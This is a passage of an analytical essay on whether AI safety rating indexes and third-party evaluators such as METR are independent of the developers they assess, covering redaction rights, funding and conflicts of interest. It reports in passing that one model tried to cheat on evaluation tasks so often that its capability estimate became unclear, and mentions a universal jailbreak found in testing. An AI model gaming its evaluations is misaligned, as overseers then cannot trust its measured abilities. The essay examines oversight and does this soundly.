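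This safeguard works only when misconduct becomes public. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little evidence about governance, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers. The absence of reports could mean that a company treats its critics well or that its critics are too frightened to speak. Companies that attract many journalists and lawsuits have more of their failures on record, so part of the difference between companies may reflect how closely others watch them.

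### A publisher that campaigns for regulation

The Future of Life Institute wants governments to regulate AI much more strictly, and poor grades help it make that case. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI safety rules. On 4 December it published the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposed federal law that would require independent safety testing and ban the most dangerous systems. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's press release for the December index, combined the grades with Tegmark's complaint that AI companies "remain less regulated than restaurants".

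Raters who want regulation would be biased towards harsh grades, probably for every company. Giving even the best company a C+ helps their campaign, but putting OpenAI ahead of Google DeepMind does little for it. The order is therefore more trustworthy than the grades, as with the rankings from companies that sell guardrails.

The choice of domains fits this pattern. The institute says it includes existential safety even though the leading governance frameworks don't explicitly cover it. Based on the published letter grades, removing that domain would raise the companies' averages (Anthropic's would go from 2.55 to 2.80) but leave the order of all nine unchanged. There is a reasonable case for including it, since several of these companies are trying to build AI that exceeds human abilities, but readers who doubt that such AI is an existential danger will probably find the overall grades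 too harsh.

One indicator is harder to defend because the institute uses it to grade companies partly on support for its own campaign. It records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, which the institute recruited public figures to sign, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be controlled safely. With equal weights, the indicator could add at most 0.07 to a company's overall score, too little to affect most of the ranking. But Z.ai, whose chief executive signed the statement, finished only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba.

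Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release open models, because their customers can add their own safety controls. The objection is partly fair for the indicator on preventing users from removing a model's safeguards, since this is much harder once anyone can download the weights. But it doesn't explain why Mistral came last, because Alibaba also releases open models and got a C− for current harms, where Mistral got an F. Mistral also got an F for safety frameworks, and a company that releases open models can still publish one. Stelling and colleagues list Mistral among six companies that hadn't published the frameworks they promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

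The institute responds to concerns about its own views by having outside reviewers do all the grading. It says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. They grade against absolute standards, so no fixed number of companies has to fail. The institute also publishes the evidence they saw, including the survey answers, so another panel could regrade the companies from the same material.

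However, the institute chooses the reviewers as well as the indicators. Axios noted that several reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. Stuart Russell has publicly warned of the dangers for years, David Krueger initiated a well-known statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and Sneha Revanur leads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI rules. The institute evidently doesn't count such positions as conflicts of interest. Excluding everyone with a strong view would remove many of the people who know the subject best, so it would be better to add some well-informed sceptics to the panel.

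The institute keeps individual grades confidential, which may help reviewers grade frankly but prevents outsiders from checking whether the campaigners on the panel grade more harshly than the others. Publishing the highest and lowest grade in each domain, without names, would show how much the result depends on who sits on the panel.

Donations are a less obvious source of bias. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, years before founding xAI, and xAI's F suggests that the gift did not raise its grade. The institute's largest known gift came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and was worth more than $600 million at the time. A reserve of that size should make the institute less dependent on any current donor, but donors who fear AI still give it an incentive to grade harshly.

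### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI, a non-profit based in France, grades only companies' safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues describe how its researchers scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, each from 0 to 100 per cent. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

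Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that these low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. They also calculated that a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score only 51 per cent, though companies could still improve a lot by copying one another.

SaferAI checks whether a company's framework commits it to a process, not whether the process is good or whether the company follows it. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a company that promises outside audits and then picks auditors with too little expertise or independence. SaferAI does give less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will", which makes it harder to score well with vague promises.

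A more specific conflict is that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates. G42 then came third with 24 per cent, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose the help in a footnote but don't say whether G42 paid for it. A US rule addresses the same conflict by forbidding credit rating agencies from rating products they helped design.

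G42 may have earned its score simply because people who know what a good framework should contain helped it write one. SaferAI publishes a quotation and its reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so sceptics can compare G42's marks with those of companies that used similar wording. That makes favouritism easier to detect than in the Future of Life Institute's index, where reviewers choose their own weights. But SaferAI could have avoided the problem by having someone else score G42.

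### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about topics such as training data, energy use and how they handle misuse. The researchers come mainly from American universities. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, although the researchers had also revised the indicators and the list of companies.

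This index measures disclosure, so it avoids part of the problem with grading documents. But its scores can't be used as safety grades, because a company that openly described poor safety practices could outscore a careful but secretive one.

This index gives developers more opportunity to respond than the other two describe giving. In 2023, the researchers sent companies their draft scores and let them object before publication. Since 2024, they have asked companies to submit their own transparency reports and have discussed the contents with them. In the first year of this system, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and for three companies this information accounted for roughly half their points.

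That is much clearer evidence of an effect than the Future of Life Institute's survey provides, because the researchers could identify which points came from new disclosures. It also means low scores partly reflect a lack of effort. For the 2025 edition, the researchers themselves had to compile the information on six companies, including Anthropic and xAI. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher.

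One of the lead researchers, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose this and explain that they had already settled the scores and that a colleague independently reviewed his work. The case resembles that of the credit analysts who inflated their future employers' ratings before they moved, but there is no sign of similar bias. Google's score fell 6 points from the year before, compared with 5 for Anthropic.

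| Index | Publisher | What it grades | How developers can respond | Disclosed tie to a rated firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Non-profit that campaigns for regulation | Policies, testing, harms and public positions | Survey before grading; corrections by email | None found for the reviewers, according to the institute |
| SaferAI's ratings | Non-profit | Published safety frameworks | Can contest the published reasoning for each score | Helped write G42's framework |
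| Foundation Model Transparency Index | University researchers | Disclosure | Own report and discussion with the researchers | One researcher later joined Google |

### What agreement between the indexes would prove

The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI both graded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and ranked them in nearly the same order. The only difference is that SaferAI put Meta ahead of Google DeepMind, by 21 per cent to 20. Two random rankings of five companies would agree this closely only about 4 per cent of the time.

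But the two rankings aren't independent. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks and much of the evidence from SaferAI, though its own reviewers did the grading. In the other domains, the institute's reviewers often read the same kinds of company documents as SaferAI. If a company's documents misrepresent what it does, both raters will make the same mistake. Agreement between them therefore doesn't prove that they're accurate, just as agreement between credit agencies didn't prove that their CDO ratings were accurate.

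The Foundation Model Transparency Index agrees less with the other two. OpenAI came second in both safety rankings but fifth of the six companies that the transparency researchers have scored every year. It was behind Amazon, although SaferAI had given OpenAI 33 per cent and Amazon 18 per cent. DeepSeek got an F from the Future of Life Institute but a middling score for transparency. The results can differ without any of the indexes being wrong, since a company can test its models carefully and still keep its training data secret.

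All three put xAI near the bottom of the companies they all cover, so one publisher's dislike of the company probably doesn't explain its poor grades. xAI may still do more safety work than it discloses. Only an evaluator with internal access could check, by comparing the published record with what happens inside the company.

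## What evaluators report about access and redaction

Evaluators with inside access to a developer usually have to give it some control over what they publish. Their contracts are confidential, so most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from evaluators' own statements. METR is a useful case because it describes its terms at the top of many of its reports. It also accepts no money from AI companies but makes heavy use of free access to their models, so if its work for developers has made it lenient, the likely reason is access.

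### METR's terms in three reports

METR published three reports in 2026 under quite different terms. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, examined whether AI agents inside four companies could start operating without permission. In June, METR evaluated a single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

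| Report | Access METR got | Developer's power over the text | What readers didn't get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | The most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with their raw written reasoning; unpublished information on abilities, internal use and the pace of progress | No right to approve the report; each company could redact or anonymise its own non-public information, or withdraw without notice | Some supporting details, some unflattering claims, and comparisons between companies |
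| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The final model and a "railfree" version; raw written reasoning; answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post | Nothing that affected the conclusions or tone, according to METR |
| Anthropic assessment, November | About eleven weeks of internal data, and staff interviews | Anthropic could redact any non-public information; METR could disclose that it had done so | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

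For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would check only for confidential information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

That legal right may have covered one of METR's main conclusions. METR normally estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat so often that this estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR therefore relied partly on test scores from OpenAI to judge that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. If those scores weren't public, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing that judgement.

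The November assessment was much larger. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic could decline individual requests but gave more access than METR had expected. METR neither requested nor had access to the unreleased models. It kept control of its methods and conclusions.

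METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Brinsa quotes METR as conceding that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations, and its team wasn't unanimous on the main estimate. Another expert with the same material might have reached a different conclusion. A redaction notice, like a disclosed conflict of interest, alerts readers to a problem but doesn't help them judge how much to discount the verdict.

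### Different terms from the same developer

OpenAI's approval clause in June was the same one METR had accepted for its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. By contrast, METR's reports describe three different arrangements with Anthropic within seven weeks.

METR tested Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, over 10 business days and drafted a summary for Anthropic's system card (METR, 2026). Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version. METR (2026) reported the same terms for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, four days after publishing the large assessment in which Anthropic could only redact text.

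A short review of part of Anthropic's August risk report, which sets out the dangers of its models, came in between. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) stated in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions, though they made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic, including an improvement to a method. They had begun the review before Anthropic announced closer access for METR, and expected later work to have different terms.

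Editing is harder to notice than a veto, which hurts the developer if the evaluator can tell anyone about it. Readers can see a redaction notice, but they can't see that "we are concerned" has become "we are uncertain". METR's sign-off protects it against changes it thinks are false, but gives less protection against a series of small, defensible changes that an evaluator accepts because it wants its summary in the system card.

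### Restraint before the developer sees a draft

When METR reports that a developer's review changed no conclusions, it is describing what happened after it wrote a draft. An evaluator that wants to be invited back can soften a report while drafting it, without being asked.

METR acknowledged that its reliance on strong working relationships with companies influenced both the design of the Frontier Risk Report exercise and smaller decisions along the way. Each company could withdraw silently at any point until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions and mentioned them only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It also tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

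METR sometimes held back an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. Any careful evaluator should drop a claim it can't defend, so this would be bias only if METR included equally weak claims that flattered a company. Nobody outside METR can compare the unflattering claims it held back with the flattering ones it included.

This is some of the most direct evidence that an AI evaluator's dependence on access changes what it publishes. The changes METR describes are small and do not alter its conclusions, as the earlier model of an evaluator's choice would predict. METR stands by the report. Because it disclosed these decisions, METR looks worse than evaluators that may have made the same ones but publish nothing about them.

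One important improvement over earlier terms was that the four companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

### METR's criticism of Anthropic

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. In a review published that May, METR wrote that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

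METR added that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes unpublished material that Anthropic supplied, such as an internal review of the risk report and some results from monitoring its research for signs of acceleration. METR published this updated review, which anticipates Anthropic's corrections, alongside the original. Publishing only the updated version would have hidden how weak Anthropic's first report was.

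METR doesn't seem to have lost access because of its criticism. Anthropic opened its internal data to METR that August, and in October it announced that a METR team would become embedded evaluators, with access like an employee's. This single case shows that an evaluator can publish serious criticism and be invited back on better terms, but not how often evaluators lose their next invitation after a harsh verdict.

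METR contradicted Anthropic again in November. According to Brinsa, Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less sure in the private version of its report. From that version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), so it had a strong reason to want a review that drew little attention.

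In both reviews, however, METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. An honest evaluator would write the same if the models were low-risk, but a lenient one might too. Recommending that a developer delay or withdraw a valuable model would be a harder test of independence, and none of METR's 2026 reports for developers described here makes such a recommendation.

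### The developers' case for reviewing drafts

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two good reasons for developers to check a report before it appears. Some safety information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Anthropic's approach is to show evaluators far more than it could publish and let them share evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. If developers couldn't review drafts at all, they would probably show evaluators less.

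METR largely agrees. In its view, it is "very reasonable" for a developer to make sure a report doesn't accidentally reveal valuable technical details, and outside evaluation works better if companies can share such details in confidence.

The case for redaction is strongest for instructions. A report that explains how to get around a safeguard could help an attacker before the developer has fixed it, and one that explains a training method could save a competitor months of work. In November, Anthropic told METR that its redactions were aimed at information that could accelerate other developers. Brinsa cites a post by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. People who worry about the speed of AI development would see this as a safety reason for redaction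 as well as a commercial one.

But these reasons justify less control than developers have sometimes had. They support removing a particular secret, but not blocking a conclusion that can be stated without it or editing an evaluator's wording. The court in the NSS Labs case similarly distinguished how well a product performed from how it worked.

Sensitive information is hard to separate from embarrassing information in a study of research speed, where the performance of unreleased models is itself a secret. The same fact can also be both. An outsider who sees only the redaction cannot tell which concern led the developer to make it.

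Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects more broadly to private evidence. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. She argues that the science of losing control of AI is too immature for an evaluator simply to verify a company's claims, as an accountant verifies a balance sheet. Companies don't make standard claims that someone could check, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. An evaluator's verdict is therefore mostly judgement, and the field can't develop standards if the evidence behind each judgement stays hidden. The split within METR's team in November suggests that she is right about how much depends on judgement.

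The other objection is that a developer can end the access it grants whenever it likes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff for the job. METR's November reports, which came out after Gyges wrote this, were more critical than one would expect from an evaluator with no independence. But they don't affect the point about authority, because Anthropic made its commitment voluntarily and could withdraw it, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisor after a bad report.

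### How developers respond to findings

Even a candid report may not change what developers do. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, looked for public evidence that developers act on what outsiders find. Its researchers collected 449 reports on advanced AI models, published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings.

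Fewer than half of the findings were complaints about a particular model that a developer could fix. The researchers classified 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might count as a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. They found no specific and proportionate response to 154 of the 179, or 86 per cent. A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and the company publicly documented it and credited the finding.

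That definition probably makes developers look less responsive than they are, because it counts a company as not having responded if it fixes a flaw quietly or announces the fix without mentioning who found the problem. If companies had silently dealt with half of the 154 findings, the share with a response would rise from 14 to 57 per cent. The Belfer Center therefore limits its conclusion to public evidence. The 86 per cent figure is a better measure of how rarely an outsider can trace a fix back to a finding than of how often developers neglect findings.

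The study could also overstate success, because a documented fix may not work. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it found a universal jailbreak, a way past the model's safeguards for many kinds of request, in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute couldn't properly test the final version to check the fix. OpenAI released the model, as it was entitled to do.

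Governments did little more with the findings. The Belfer Center found signs that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse results, but only one case involved binding action. AI evaluators have no equivalent of the regulator that backed Gujarat's auditors.

Evaluators may be able to publish criticism and keep their access partly because their reports have weak consequences. A developer that can release its model anyway loses little from a bad report, so it has little reason to punish the evaluator. If a harsh verdict could stop a release, a developer would have much more to gain by choosing a gentler evaluator. Developers have treated METR well so far, but that might not last under stricter laws unless those laws also protected its access.

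### Evaluations that never become public

Readers of published reports can't learn about evaluations that a developer never requested or stopped halfway. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI completed the exercise behind the Frontier Risk Report, but companies could leave it without public notice, so readers can't tell from the report whether another company started and left. A company that did leave may have run short of staff or disliked what METR was finding.

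Suppose evaluators begin ten assessments, and three are heading for harsh verdicts. If developers pull out of two of those three and complete the rest, the public sees eight reports, one of them harsh. The rate of harsh verdicts is then 12.5 per cent, instead of the 30 per cent it would have been with all ten. The published record is too favourable even if every report in it is accurate and unedited. This is a form of rating shopping in which developers select among assessments instead of scores.

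Evaluators' duty of confidentiality hides cancelled evaluations from the public. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with on an unreleased model, and that they refer to it by a codename. This is a sensible precaution against leaks that could move share prices or help competitors, but it also means that most of METR's staff couldn't tell a journalist whether a developer had cancelled an evaluation.

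METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 entries for published evaluations of models. Twelve are for evaluations done in partnership with developers, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three are for evaluations done without any company involvement, on Chinese open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR could test without asking permission.

xAI has also given METR access and free use of its models, but the list contains no evaluation of an xAI model. METR may only have used them for research or engineering, so the gap isn't evidence that xAI suppressed anything. It does illustrate how little an outsider can infer from an absence. Developers that work with evaluators at least expose themselves to criticism, while one that never invites them in has no critical report to explain.

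### Deep access against public ranking

Parents and corporate buyers would like a table that ranks developers by how safe they are internally, but evaluators with the access to make one have reasons not to. If a developer knows that its private evidence will go into a ranking, every weakness it reveals may put it behind a rival that revealed less. Without a ranking, the same admission does it much less harm. METR got four competitors to share their internal models at the same time partly by not comparing the companies with one another.

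Buck, a researcher at Redwood Research, which also reviews developers' safety work, described this trade-off in a post on the forum LessWrong. He uses "evidence-laundering", which he doesn't mean as an insult, for drawing public conclusions from evidence that stays private. He thinks comparison helps press companies to behave better, but makes them less willing to share information with an evaluator that wants to inform people about the overall level of risk.

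Buck's classification of existing projects fits this. He lists four that at least partly turn companies' private evidence into public conclusions, and rates all four as hard to use for comparing developers. He calls the Frontier Risk Report "very hard (deliberately)". Of the seven entries that don't rely on such evidence, he rates five as easy to use for comparison, including the Future of Life Institute's index and SaferAI's ratings. These are one person's judgements about a small group of projects, and some of the projects would be hard to use for comparison anyway because each examines a different danger at a single company.

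Letting each developer redact its own report can also make the reports harder to compare. If one developer removes its figures on security and another removes its figures on training, readers can't compare the two companies' figures on either subject. An evaluator that had seen both sets of figures could still rank the companies, but readers would have to trust the ranking.

A rater could try to force disclosure by giving low scores to developers that reveal nothing. Suppose developers' true scores on some safeguard are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the rater gives 50 to any developer that stays silent. Developers below 50 then stay silent, and their true scores average 25. If the rater lowers the score for silence to match that average, developers between 25 and 50 gain by disclosing, and the average among those still silent falls to 12.5. Repeating this drives the score for silence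 towards zero, where nearly every developer does better by disclosing.

The argument assumes that developers stay silent only to hide poor results, but they may also want to protect a secret or save their staff's time, so a score of zero can be badly wrong. Buck gives the example of AI Lab Watch, a project that rated developers from public information. It initially marked Google down on security because the company disclosed little about its security, and this made the rating less credible to some people at Google DeepMind. They could see safeguards that the rater couldn't, which gave them a reason to dismiss its other criticisms too.

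## Records of who funds, pays and employs AI evaluators

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, gives the broadest view of who funds AI evaluators. It lists every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for advanced models, and traces each one to the organisation that ran it and then to that organisation's funders.

Developers ran 68 per cent of the 519 evaluations themselves. Outsiders ran the other 166 or so, just over two per system card. The same outside evaluators appear on different developers' cards, and some receive money from developers they help evaluate. Much of their funding comes from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources.

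These figures count every evaluation equally, whether it was an afternoon's check or a two-month study. Developers also write the system cards and decide what to cite, so any outside test they left out is missing from the map.

### What the funding map can show

The researchers found that funding was significantly more concentrated than chance alone would produce. Even randomly assigned funding would be somewhat concentrated. If 20 evaluators each drew one of ten funders at random, the average funder would have two evaluators, but the most popular would usually have four or five. A test against chance typically repeats a draw like this many times and checks how often the result is at least as concentrated as the real funding. If that rarely happens, chance is a poor explanation for the concentration in the real funding.

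Few foundations care about AI risk and few organisations can test advanced models, so funding would probably be concentrated even if no funder ever commented on a result. Concentration matters mainly because evaluators that share a funder may also share its blind spots or worry about its opinion. If they do, their agreement with one another is weaker evidence that they are right.

The map also includes only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose, so it could overstate or understate a funder's share. Suppose a group of evaluators discloses $10 million in funding, $4 million of it from one foundation, and receives another $10 million that it doesn't disclose. The foundation's true share could be anything from 20 to 70 per cent. If developers supplied the undisclosed half, the map would make the evaluators look far more independent than they are.

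Evaluators differ in how much they publish about their funding. Epoch AI's *Funders* gives the date and amount of every donation of $70,000 or more, including at least $34.6 million in total from Coefficient Giving since March 2025. METR names many of its donors on its website but doesn't say how much each gave. Its confidentiality policy sorts information, including details of funding and relationships with developers, into six levels, and METR describes the most secret as siloed even internally. A donor may have a good reason for privacy, but readers then can't judge how much the evaluator depends on that donor's money.

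### Anthropic and Accenture

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture, a large consultancy, would provide it with embedded evaluators. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the work includes attacking models to find weaknesses, testing safeguards and assessing whether models behave as their developer intends (alignment).

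Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. If spread evenly, Anthropic's share would be at least $200 million a year, more than twice the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute. Building capacity could include training staff or writing software, so the money isn't simply a fee for evaluating Claude. But Anthropic does pay for the evaluation directly, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

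Anthropic and Accenture already did a lot of other business together. In December 2025 Anthropic made Accenture a leading partner for Claude Code, its programming tool, and offered the tool to tens of thousands of Accenture's developers. The companies also planned joint products for banks, hospitals and governments. Accenture has since become the largest user of Claude Code, according to Stanciuc. It also sells clients help with using Claude from what it calls "a ready-made bench of Claude experts", and the two companies have launched a security product called Cyber.AI.

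| Who pays | Who receives | What for | Amount announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accenture | Embedded evaluation | At least $1 billion expected from each company for building capacity |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Claude Code for Accenture's own developers | Not stated |
| Accenture's clients | Accenture | Help with deploying Claude | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Consultancies in its partner network, including Accenture | Programmes and funding for partners | An initial $100 million for 2026, for the whole network |

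Accenture's earnings from deploying Claude are therefore unknown, although they matter more than the evaluation fee. Suppose Accenture made a profit of $20 million a year from evaluation and $80 million from its other Claude work. A falling-out with Anthropic could then cost it $100 million a year, five times the profit from evaluation alone.

This conflict goes beyond the one in the Indian credit-rating study, because Accenture also sells its clients help with Claude, the product it evaluates. A harsh verdict could discourage those clients from buying that help, even if Anthropic renewed every contract.

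Accenture also has some reasons not to be lenient. If Claude failed badly at a bank that had installed it on Accenture's advice, the bank would blame Accenture too. TechInformed's *Accenture, Anthropic expand Claude partnership with 30,000-employee training program* reported that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI eight days earlier, so it could offer worried clients ChatGPT instead. But Accenture could protect its clients by warning them privately, without publishing anything that would embarrass Anthropic.

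Anthropic says it chose Accenture because a consultancy knows how businesses use AI. This knowledge is useful, and a non-profit that mostly studies catastrophic risks may lack it. But Accenture gains it from the same client work that creates its conflict of interest.

On the day of the announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The Forum asks in its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) that embedded evaluators have no "other significant commercial business" with the companies they evaluate. Accenture would fail that condition. The Forum's members have an interest in the condition, because excluding consultancies would leave more of the work for non-profits like METR, but the evidence on ancillary services still supports it.

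In October Anthropic set a different test, under which evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A company as large as Accenture could pass, because it would easily survive losing Anthropic's business. But a company can want to keep business it doesn't need to survive, so Anthropic's test excludes less than the Forum's.

According to Stanciuc, Anthropic said that the money for evaluators should eventually come from a pooled fund or from government, and that it was paying Accenture directly because neither source existed yet. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) sketches a pooled fund whose administrator would pay evaluators when they reached agreed milestones, without needing to see their findings.

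Developers may keep paying evaluators directly for longer than Anthropic would like. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance. Under that wording, each developer hires its own auditor, much as industrial plants in Gujarat did before the trial there.

### OpenAI's offer to pay every assessor

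According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all its outside assessors payment in cash, credits for using its models, or both. Some assessors decline it, and OpenAI never makes payment depend on the results.

OpenAI's offer to pay all its assessors is sensible because thorough testing is expensive, and a small evaluator might otherwise have to turn the work down. Making the offer to everyone also stops OpenAI from rewarding only the assessors it likes. But the policy doesn't identify who accepted, so readers of an OpenAI system card can't use the policy to tell which assessors were paid.

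OpenAI also published extracts from its contracts, and the terms may explain some gaps in the ICML map. One extract defines confidential information to include "the terms and conditions of this Agreement". Under that clause, an assessor would apparently need OpenAI's permission to tell readers what it was paid. The extracts are illustrative, and OpenAI may give permission freely. It could remove the doubt by letting every assessor disclose its fee.

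Developers also fund the tests that evaluators use. In 2024 Anthropic announced that it would pay outside groups to create new benchmarks for advanced models, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic aims to fix one of the biggest problems in AI*. An evaluator that took no money from Anthropic could still use one of these benchmarks and so rely on design choices made by a group that Anthropic had paid.

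### METR's donors and free tokens

METR's income comes mainly from donations. Its donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), several large foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of the leading ones.

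METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it does accept free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for using their models. OpenAI lists model credits as a form of compensation. Both descriptions can be accurate, depending partly on how funding is defined, but a reader who sees only METR's might underestimate what it receives.

How METR uses free tokens matters more than what they are called. If OpenAI gives METR free use of a model so that METR can test it, METR gains little beyond the chance to do the test. But METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering, which saves money it would otherwise have to raise. Five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon) have provided tokens and access, so METR could probably replace one developer's tokens more easily than its access to that developer's unreleased models.

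AVERI, an auditing non-profit led by Miles Brundage, also refuses cash from the leading AI companies and their executives but accepts credits from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Asked on X whether Google DeepMind had paid for AVERI's audit of it, Brundage replied that AVERI "didn't take any compensation for this work", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

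Donors can pay for evaluators' computing instead of developers. Epoch AI lists a $600,000 grant from Coefficient Giving in July 2026 for a computing budget. METR may need much more than that, and the cost of buying its own tokens would show how much its independence currently depends on developers' generosity. METR could publish the retail value of the free tokens it uses each year, by developer.

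### Donors who invest in developers

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money can still take money from the developer's shareholders. Anthropic's May 2021 announcement of its first large funding round listed Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Eric Schmidt and Dustin Moskovitz among the other investors. Tallinn is a founder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have led to donations to METR. Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, which has also donated to METR. Moskovitz is a main funder of Coefficient Giving, which supports Epoch AI.

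Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support AI evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that this undermines the evaluators' claims to independence. He asks how people would react if investors in oil companies paid, through a charity, for the groups that inspect those companies.

The analogy is fair about appearances, but for the shares to influence a report, the donor would have to care how the report affected them, and the evaluator would have to know or guess this and expect to lose a grant if the report was harsh. METR contradicted Anthropic in November 2026, in the weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, which is some evidence against strong pressure of this kind.

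Investors don't always benefit from a softened report. Someone who plans to hold shares for ten years may want to hear about a dangerous flaw before it causes a disaster, while someone about to sell would prefer the news to come later. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) models how evaluators, developers and funders respond to one another. In its model, money flows towards developers with high scores, which gives existing investors a reason to welcome good results on capability tests, whatever they think about safety.

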